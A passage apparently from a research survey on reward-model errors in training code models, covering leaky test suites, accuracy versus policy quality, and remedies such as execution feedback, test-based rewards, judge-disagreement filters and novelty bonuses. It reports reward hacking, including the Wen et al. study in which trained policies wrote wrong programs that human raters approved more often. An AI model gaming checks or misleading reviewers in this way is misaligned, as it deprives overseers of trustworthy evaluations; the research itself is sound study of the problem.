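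The three-solution example violates the model's assumption because the reward model overvalues one program every time it appears. Weak tests cause the same kind of error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that most studies of noisy rewards decide at random on each attempt whether to reverse the result, whereas an incomplete test suite consistently rewards the same wrong code. These errors are also common. The public tests examined in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) caught only 82% to 91% of faulty programs.

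*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that a checker with fewer errors can produce a worse policy. In one experiment, the checker accepted numerical answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. The researchers then halved this range to cover only answers above the right one, or only those below it. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first with the halved range, but training went worse, especially for one of the model families. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range systematically pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. By the end of training, the checker accepted nearly all of the policy's wrong answers with either kind of range, because the policy had learned to give wrong answers that fell inside it.

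These results do not establish that a false positive always does more harm than a false negative, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explicitly declines to draw that conclusion from its own experiments. In one experiment, a small language model judged programs during training. It accepted most of the correct programs, but its approvals were less often right than those of a larger judge. Accepting most correct programs did not ensure useful rewards, but each judge had only one training run, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of false positives.

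An overvalued response is most dangerous when the policy already produces it often or can easily learn to. Even if a reward model greatly overvalues a bizarre program, the error has no effect if the policy never writes that program.

### Which errors new labels can correct

Developers may find the reward model's mistakes by collecting new comparisons from the trained policy. In the three-solution example, suppose they sample four programs for each of many similar problems. The wrong solution appears in 91% of these sets of four. The novel solution appears in 3%, down from 34% before training.

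Raters therefore have many opportunities to catch the overvalued program, provided they can recognise the fault. If they missed it the first time because they never tried an input that triggers it, they will probably miss it again under the same conditions, and the new labels will repeat the error. A test that exposes the fault would correct the score quickly.

Raters rarely see the undervalued solution, so even those who would now judge it correctly have little chance to do so. Developers who read the policy's responses are also unlikely to notice that it is missing.

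Correcting the scores may not restore the novel solution either. Suppose new labels correct the scores of all three programs, and developers continue training with the KL penalty measured from the trained policy instead of the original model. Correctness recovers to 90%, but the novel solution ends at only 1.2%, compared with 13.5% if the reward model had never undervalued it. The novel and usual solutions now score the same, so further training doesn't change the ratio between them.

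*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a toy experiment to show how updating the reward model can help. The reward model was accurate on the first policy's responses but became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. The researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model, giving more weight to data that resembled the current policy's responses. The policy was nearly optimal by the third round, while standard training stagnated.

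This weighting favours correcting overvalued responses. It multiplies each example's influence by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the data were collected. Among the three solutions, the wrong program has a weight of about 1.5 and the novel one about 0.07. Training would do little to improve the reward model's score for a solution that the policy had stopped producing.

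### Programs that misled student raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues ran a programming experiment to test how overvaluation affects the people who check a policy's work. They fine-tuned the open model DeepSeek-Coder-7B on correct solutions to contest problems, then trained it further with PPO.

For this experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated their raters' reliance on a few simple tests. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were the ones that programs from the starting model passed most often. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters.

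Ten students then judged programs that the model wrote for 250 problems before and after this training. They did not know which version had written a program, and no student saw the same problem twice. They were paid more for correct verdicts, up to $9 for one given with full confidence.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
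| Wrong programs that raters approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters' overall approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues counted false approvals only on problems that both policies got wrong, so that the counts were comparable. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained policy's programs. With so few students, the average increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

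The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort does not explain the increase. Wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas those from the starting model typically failed the first. In one pair, the trained policy's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% of the full set for the starting model's program.

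The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so students who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The experiment provides little evidence about undervaluation, because a correct program passes every test, including the two easiest. It also doesn't show how a learned reward model would have scored the complicated programs. A learned model might have marked them down, as Zhang and Shen's did with a dense but correct program. The two-test reward did not depend on readability, so it doesn't directly explain why the programs became harder to read.

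It also doesn't fully explain why correctness barely improved. Suppose 30% of the starting model's programs are correct, another 20% are faulty but pass the two easiest tests, and the rest fail. An ideal policy that learned to pass those two tests every time, while keeping the same ratio of correct to faulty programs among those that pass, would be correct 60% of the time. Programs that handle only simple inputs may have been easier for the actual policy to learn, but a fault in the training set-up could also have limited its improvement.

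Fluri, Chandna and Carroll found such faults in the study's code. The code cut off each problem description after 384 tokens, so about 30% of the programming problems lost part of their text. A policy that can't see all the requirements may be unable to write a correct program, but it can still learn to pass two easy tests. Fluri and colleagues argue that the truncation made the training unrealistic and could explain part of the result, though they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect on programming. They did not repeat that experiment.

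The critics did repeat part of a second experiment from the study, in which a policy answered questions about long stories. In the original experiment, the code cut the stories to less than a tenth of their average length, and the reward model did not receive them at all. When the critics supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose along with the reward, whereas in the original experiment the reward rose without an improvement in accuracy.

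It also did not recur when the critics put the missing-text problems back into their new set-up, although accuracy was much lower. The cut-off stories therefore cannot be the only reason the two studies differ. The critics did not repeat the human judgements in either experiment.

In their reply, the researchers say that popular training software commonly shortens text and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They say they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

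The reply about withheld stories doesn't apply to the programming experiment, where the missing text was part of the task. The experiment remains good evidence that a policy trained on shallow checks can write wrong programs that people approve more often, because the students' verdicts don't depend on why the policy learned to write those programs. It is still uncertain whether ordinary RLHF, with complete problem descriptions and a learned reward model, would have the same effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every test, correctness improved and false approvals rose much less.

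### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

If the direction of errors matters so much, two reward models with similar accuracy could produce very different policies, and a less accurate one could even produce the better policy. Suppose half of a starting model's programs are correct. One reward model scores every correct program 1 and every faulty one 0, except for an unusual kind of faulty program that makes up 1% of the responses, which it scores 2. A second reward model scores every faulty program 0, a fifth of the correct ones −1, and the other correct ones 1.

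| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Correct after ideal training (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Overvalues one rare fault | 98% | 25% |
| Undervalues a fifth of correct programs | 80% | 99% |

Accuracy is more informative when errors are random. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out what to expect if a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both with normal distributions. If σ₁ is the standard deviation of the true reward and σ₂ that of the noise, the share of an increase in score that reflects real improvement is

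σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The matching accuracy was calculated numerically, but it also has an exact formula, 1/2 + arctan(σ₁ / σ₂) / π. With a reward model that is 60% accurate, the real improvement would be about 10% of the improvement in its scores. The share rises to half at 75% accuracy and to about 90% at 90% accuracy.

To test the relationship, Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. Each model took a turn as the gold standard, and the other nine served as imperfect substitutes for it. The researchers measured how much of the available improvement each substitute delivered:

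(gold reward after training on the substitute − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward after training on the gold model − gold reward at the start)

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure under best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scored of several responses, and 0.61 under PPO, which changes the policy itself. Reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different results, and some fell far from the line that the noise formula predicts. These reward models differed mainly in how many labels were randomly wrong, so the study probably understates how misleading accuracy can be when raters share a systematic error.

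Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes instead of a simulated gold standard. They had nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's choices. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. DPO on a fixed set of responses gives a policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model than PPO does.

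The reward models' accuracy on a separate set of human preferences predicted the policies' ranking well, with a correlation of 0.77. Their accuracy on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with that ranking. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the untrained policy, though the differences were within the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues also measured how often each reward model chose a correct program over a faulty one on short Python problems. The correlation between this accuracy and the policies' scores in the human vote, calculated from their published figures, is only about 0.4. InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the correct program in 44% of pairs, but the policy trained with it came third of nine. The votes covered all kinds of requests and measured what people liked, so a policy could do well in them while writing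 faulty code.

The same Python problems also provided more direct evidence of overvaluation. The researchers had each reward model choose the best of up to 32 programs. For many reward models, the chosen programs got worse as the number of programs to choose from grew, even though a larger sample should make it easier to find a correct one. The larger samples evidently gave those models more faulty programs to overvalue.

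Later studies found that how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes policies trained with 17 reward models on multilingual prompts. The reward models' accuracy on one benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' quality, while accuracy on another explained more than 60%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict results for best-of-n sampling. For RLHF, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same base model.

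The choice of reward model may sometimes make little difference on code. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of several sizes and found that coding results differed by less than 1%. In conversation, larger reward models produced better policies, while the policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model wrote longer answers to get higher scores. Higher accuracy on RewardBench did not always mean a better policy.

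Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* and claim that moderately accurate reward models work best. They trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions, using versions of a reward model saved at different points in its training. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 77%, depending on the version and on whether it judged relevance, factuality or completeness. Versions of intermediate accuracy produced the best language models, which the researchers attribute to better-matched rewards and less overfitting.

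The evidence for this paradox is weak, because other reward models scored the final policies. These scoring models were 69.6% accurate on relevance, 77.8% on factuality and 70.9% on completeness, about the same as the best reward models used in training. If a policy improved in a way that the scoring model got wrong, it would appear to get worse. The accuracy of the reward models used in training also varied with how long they had trained, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset and one reward model architecture.

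A less accurate reward model can also be a better teacher, independently of overfitting, if its scores are more spread out. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy alone therefore does not measure how useful a reward model is. A reward model that gives correct programs 0.81 and faulty ones 0.80 is perfectly accurate, but with β at 0.2, training on it multiplies the odds of a correct program over a faulty one by only 1.05. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the factor is 33.

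Shang and colleagues tried to make accuracy a better predictor of the policy's improvement by ignoring errors that should do little harm. Their adjusted measure does not penalise a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the gold standard. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

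How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the trained model's performance seems to depend on which responses are used to measure it. In the experiments by Wen, Lou and colleagues, accuracy on code predicted results on code better than accuracy on chat, mathematics or safety did. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when measured on pairs of one highly ranked response and one middling response, probably because training moves the policy towards responses that score well. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted human votes on the trained model better than its average accuracy did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area, but they tested only nine reward models, which is too few to confirm this.

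## Ways to reduce the error

Developers can show judges more of what a program does, use test results as labels, ignore scores that look unreliable, or reward rare solutions that work. Each remedy suits a different error.

### Letting the judge see the program run

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people compare programs by running them. A user asks for a program, two anonymous language models each write one, and the website runs both. The user can try out the resulting web page or game and edit the code before voting for one program, a tie or "both bad". The site shows both results at the same time so that users don't favour the faster model.

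The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code had run, and used them to build the BigCodeReward benchmark. It measures how often a judge's choice (either program or a tie) matches the user's vote, both when the judge sees the programs' output, which can include text logs and screenshots, and when it doesn't. The 15 judges were general language models prompted to compare programs, not trained reward models. The table gives results for six of them.

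| Judge | Accuracy from code alone | Accuracy with output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Seeing the output helped 13 of the 15 judges. The exceptions were the two InternVL3 models, which did much worse on web pages and games but better on problem-solving tasks. Output from problem-solving tasks is probably mostly text, so these models may have misread the screenshots. Calculated from the published figures, the average gain for the other 13 judges was 13.7 percentage points on diagrams, 6.8 on problem solving and 3.4 on web design.

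The users had seen the output before they voted, so the judges' gains show that seeing the same output helps judges predict users' choices. Because BigCodeReward has no gold labels, it cannot show whether the judges became better at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

As with human raters, seeing a program's output probably helps a judge less in finding hidden faults than in recognizing that strange-looking code is correct. If a program fails on one input in 100, a judge who sees it run on five inputs has a 5% chance of seeing it fail. Even with 100 inputs, the chance is only 63%. Screenshots can also miss faults. Zhuo and colleagues note that their judges saw only the initial screen, so a button that did nothing when pressed would have looked fine.

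### Critiques and tests written by models

A language model could help a rater find the input that exposes a fault in code. OpenAI's critic models improved reviews of ordinary code but did not significantly help with contest programs. People who answered questions about proposed tests judged code more accurately than those who did not.

AI assistance for raters can backfire, as incomplete explanations did in an experiment by Kaufman and Murali. They conclude that AI assistance may not make code review more reliable. Model-written assertions may also help raters, but a rater who trusts an incorrect assertion may reject a correct program for violating it.

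Help is safer when the rater can check it. Given a critique that the faulty `common` program fails on [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the rater can run the program on those lists and compare the output with the problem description. The rater has no similar test for a critique that an unfamiliar method is confusing, and such a critique might strengthen an existing bias against the method.

### Labels from test results

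Developers can also train a reward model without asking people which program is better. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *AceCoder* with tests written by language models. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 124,000 programming questions and proposed about 20 tests for each. A stronger code model then wrote a program for each question, and the researchers deleted every test that this program failed. They then dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, which left about 87,000 questions and 1.38 million tests.

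They sampled 16 programs per question and ran the tests. A pair of programs A and B entered the training data, with A as the better one, if

pass(A) > 0.8, pass(A) > pass(B) + 0.4 and pass(B) > 0

where pass is the share of tests that a program passes. The last condition leaves out programs that fail every test, often because of a small syntax error or a missing package. About 300,000 pairs met the conditions, and the researchers used them to train reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss.

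The rule avoids labels that depend on one or two unreliable tests, but it also excludes the comparisons that matter most for learning to detect hidden faults. With 16 tests, about the average here, a program that passes all 16 is never paired with one that passes more than nine. The reward model is therefore not trained directly to tell a correct program from one that almost works. The preferred program in a pair can also fail three of the 16 tests.

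To test the reward models, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 programs for each benchmark problem and let each reward model choose one. The scores are averages over several coding benchmarks.

| How the program was chosen | Base of the reward model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one answer without random sampling | None | 40.9 |
| Skywork, a general-purpose reward model | Llama 3.1 | 41.1 |
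| AceCoder reward model | Llama 3.1 | 41.6 |
| AceCoder reward model | Qwen2.5-Coder | 47.7 |

The best AceCoder model, built on Qwen2.5-Coder, beat Skywork by 6.6 points, but the version that shares Skywork's Llama base beat it by only 0.5. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on much more code before reward training, and little from the test labels. Even the 0.5 points may not be due to the labels, because the two Llama reward models were also trained on different prompts and responses.

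When the best 7-billion-parameter AceCoder reward model chose from 64 programs, it scored 49.3. Random choice would have scored 36.4 on average and perfect choice 72.3, so the reward model achieved about 36% of the possible gain over random choice.

The quality of the tests also mattered. Without the step that deleted doubtful tests, the score in the 16-program experiment fell from 47.7 to 45.2. But if the stronger model's program contains a mistake, this step deletes the correct tests that expose it, and another program with the same mistake can then look correct.

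### Training on the tests themselves

If developers have tests for every training problem, they can skip the reward model and reward the policy for passing them. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues compared the two approaches. In the test-based version, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

| Starting policy | Before training | Trained with the reward model | Trained with tests |
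|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

Training with tests had a clear advantage over training with the reward model only for the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. On one benchmark of practical programming tasks, training with the reward model lowered the base model's score from 45.8 to 41.9, while training with tests raised it to 48.6. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues suspect reward hacking. The other differences are less than a point, too small to favour either method.

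Rewarding programs for passing tests removes one cause of undervaluation, because a correct program that passes earns the full reward even if its code looks strange. It does not help with faults that the tests miss, and unusual solutions are still undervalued when the tests wrongly reject them.

An open code model described in *CWM* (2025) learned from 81,000 problems. Each program it wrote earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests within time and memory limits, and −1 otherwise. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, call rewards from automatic checks standard for mathematics and code. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, write that state-of-the-art coding models rely heavily on them.

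Both statements are background remarks in papers about new methods, and neither paper surveys developers. They suggest that tests have largely replaced human preference for deciding whether code works, at least where tests exist, but don't show how much developers still rely on human preference for other qualities.

### Qualities that tests do not measure

Zhuo and colleagues let users vote separately on correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design. Tests can check correctness and a timer can measure much of efficiency, but the other three still depend on judgement. Training a policy only to pass tests doesn't directly reward code that a colleague could understand or change.

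Some of that judgement can be automated. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewarded DiffuCoder, a diffusion language model, with the score from Pylint, which inspects Python code without running it. DiffuCoder writes a program by repeatedly refining a corrupted draft. Pylint reports likely errors, such as undefined names, as well as unused variables, unconventional style and signs of excessive complexity.

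DiffuCoder solved 67.1% of HumanEval problems when trained with the Pylint reward, compared with 53.9% when trained with a reward based on tests. The gains on two other benchmarks were below one point. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues explain that DiffuCoder's early programs passed so rarely that the tests provided almost no training signal, while Pylint still scored better failing programs above worse ones.

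These scores measure correctness, so they do not show that the code became easier to maintain. A checker can detect an unused variable, but not whether the way a program is divided into functions will make it easy to change later. Training for such qualities still requires human judgements, or models that imitate them.

### Ignoring scores on which judges disagree

When no test can check a response, developers can compare scores from several judges and disregard those on which the judges disagree. Liu, Harrington and colleagues tried this on medical and scientific questions. Two language models rated each response against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain, and the ratings became the reward.

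They trained the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt, eight in their experiments, and compares each with the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An advantage of zero contributes nothing. The researchers measured disagreement about a response as

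d = (highest rating − lowest rating) / (number of points on the scale − 1)

If d exceeds a chosen threshold, the drop-on-disagreement filter replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the responses it has kept, so the response's advantage is zero.

Suppose two judges rate four programs from 1 to 5, and the threshold is 0.3. Program D is correct but uses a novel method that only the first judge understands.

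| Program | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average | d | Reward after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |

Without the filter, D's reward of 3 is below the group's average of 3.375, so training would make the novel method less likely. The filter prevents this. But if the problem were harder and both judges gave A, B and C a 2, D's average of 3 would be the best in the group, and training without the filter would reinforce it. The filter would set D's reward to 2, the same as the others, so the policy would learn nothing from the only program that works.

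Liu, Harrington and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the judge that was more certain of its rating. They weighted each judge by 1 / (1 + variance), where the variance measures how widely the judge spread its probabilities over the possible ratings. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
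| Best single judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged and filtered | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted and filtered | 0.364 |

Filtering improved both pairs, and without it neither pair beat the best single judge. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 without a filter, 0.273 when the filter removed 2% of responses, 0.330 when it removed 5% and 0.251 when it removed 14%. Chance differences between training runs probably explain part of this pattern, since it is hard to see why removing 2% would hurt so much if removing 5% helps.

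The researchers also chose the medical threshold on prompts from the same benchmark as the final comparison, which favours the filter. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they chose the threshold on separate questions. The filtered pair scored 0.412 on GPQA Diamond and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers did not test the filter on code.

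### Mistakes that all the judges share

Disagreement is a good sign of error when judges make independent mistakes. Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of programs. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 32% of programs and are both wrong on 4%. Removing the programs they disagree on leaves 68%, and the judges are wrong on about 6% of those (4/68).

If each judge is still wrong on 20% of programs but both are wrong on 15%, they disagree on only 10%. The filter removes those programs, and the verdicts are wrong on 15/90, or 17%, of the rest. If the judges always made the same mistakes, the filter would remove nothing and the error rate would stay at 20%.

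Language-model judges share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses a formula that converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For the nine judges in the study, ρ was 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Those 51 items show no disagreement about whether the answer was right, so a filter would be likely to keep many of them.

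Choosing judges from different companies may not prevent them from making the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges on response pairs from RewardBench. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. If every judge overlooks the same hidden fault or distrusts the same unusual method, their agreement makes the wrong verdict look more reliable.

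A filter can also discard correct judgements. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that it may remove cases where only one judge notices a safety problem. It could also systematically remove novel solutions. Suppose 10% of correct programs use novel methods, and judges disagree on half of those but on only a tenth of the familiar ones. After filtering, novel methods make up 5.8% of the correct programs the policy learns from. Zhang and Shen's filter carries the same risk if novel solutions tend to receive middling scores.

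When judges disagree about a program, developers can run tests on it, if tests exist, instead of discarding it. This would keep a novel solution that only one judge understood, and would penalize a program for a fault that only one judge found, as long as the tests exposed it.

### Rewarding rare solutions that work

Training often narrows the range of solutions a model writes, even when the rewards are accurate. Le Bronnec and colleagues measured this with JPlag, a code plagiarism detector that largely ignores changes to names and layout. They trained three models with rewards based on tests and compared the programs each model wrote before and after training. The programs became more alike in 57.2% of 2,745 single-prompt comparisons and more varied in 36.1%.

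A novelty bonus works against this tendency. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, gave one only to correct solutions:

bonus = 1 − similarity to the most similar other response, if the solution is correct

bonus = 0, if it is wrong

The other responses include earlier responses to the same problem and those in the current group. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. The researchers multiply the bonus by a constant and add the result to the response's advantage. If every response in a group is correct, the ordinary advantages are all zero, and only the bonus distinguishes a new approach from a repeated one.

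Such a bonus can have a strong effect, as the earlier three-solution example shows. Suppose tests give correct programs a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 0.2 as before. Under the formula for the ideal policy, the model without a bonus produces the novel solution 14% of the time and the usual one 85%. Adding 0.3 to the novel solution's reward raises its share to 43%, while wrong programs stay below 1%. In practice the bonus would shrink as the novel method became common.

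Hu and colleagues tested the bonus on mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model solved 51.1% of problems in one attempt with the bonus, compared with 47.1% under ordinary GRPO. It solved 70.6% at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 66.4% under ordinary GRPO.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) added a reward bonus for correct responses to which a fixed copy of the starting model assigned low probability. This is close to the reverse of typicality bias, which favours likely text. They trained on logic puzzles and tested on 100 hard mathematics problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the policy trained with the bonus solved 36, only seven more than the policy trained without it.

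Le Bronnec and colleagues added a reward for groups of programs with little overlap when training models to write code. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the share of problems solved within ten attempts rose by 19.7 points over the starting models, compared with 11.5 points for training on tests alone. The reward counts every program in a group, so a wrong program can earn credit for being different. Correctness still improved, but giving the bonus only to programs that pass the tests avoids the risk of teaching the policy to produce varied wrong programs.

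Hu and colleagues compare the meaning of texts, Maniparambil and colleagues measure how likely the wording is, and JPlag compares code structure. None of these measures directly identifies a new algorithm, so a policy could earn some of the bonus by explaining the same method differently or rearranging its code. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) comes closer because it groups responses by high-level strategy and gives more weight to correct ones from small groups.

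### Finding rare solutions before they disappear

A bonus can reinforce only what the policy produces, and a policy trained on faulty scores may have almost stopped producing a novel solution.

In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) therefore collected rare solutions before training began. The task was to turn questions into SQL database queries. For each of 1,000 questions, they built an archive with a slot for each combination of approach and query structure. They repeatedly asked the starting model to solve the question with an approach that the archive lacked, and stored a query only if it gave the correct result. During reinforcement learning, they also trained the policy to reproduce the archived queries, and this term made up 5% of the training objective.

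The table compares the resulting policy with the other policy that solved about as many questions, which was trained with MaxRL. Each policy wrote 128 queries per question.

| Measure | MaxRL | EliteReplay |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved at least once | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| Distinct correct strategies per question | 6.2 | 9.1 |

Moussa and colleagues also measured what share of the starting model's correct strategies survived training. EliteReplay kept 62%, while GRPO, MaxRL and two other methods kept between 34% and 39%. Keeping more strategies helped with questions that had two valid meanings. EliteReplay produced correct queries for both meanings in 27.0% of these questions, compared with 14.2% for the best of the other trained policies. The starting model did so in 37.0%, so EliteReplay still lost some of that model's variety.

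Archives and novelty bonuses both depend on good tests. If the tests missed a fault in an unusual program, the program would earn a bonus on top of the ordinary reward, so the bonus could increase overvaluation. Essays and research plans have no such tests, so a judge would have to decide which unusual responses deserve the bonus, and it might undervalue the same ones as the reward model.

These methods also do not correct the reward model's own errors. An archive of rare correct solutions could help. Developers could pair each solution with a faulty program that uses a familiar method, then train the reward model on the pairs. This would directly target the model's tendency to undervalue such solutions, but none of these studies tried it.
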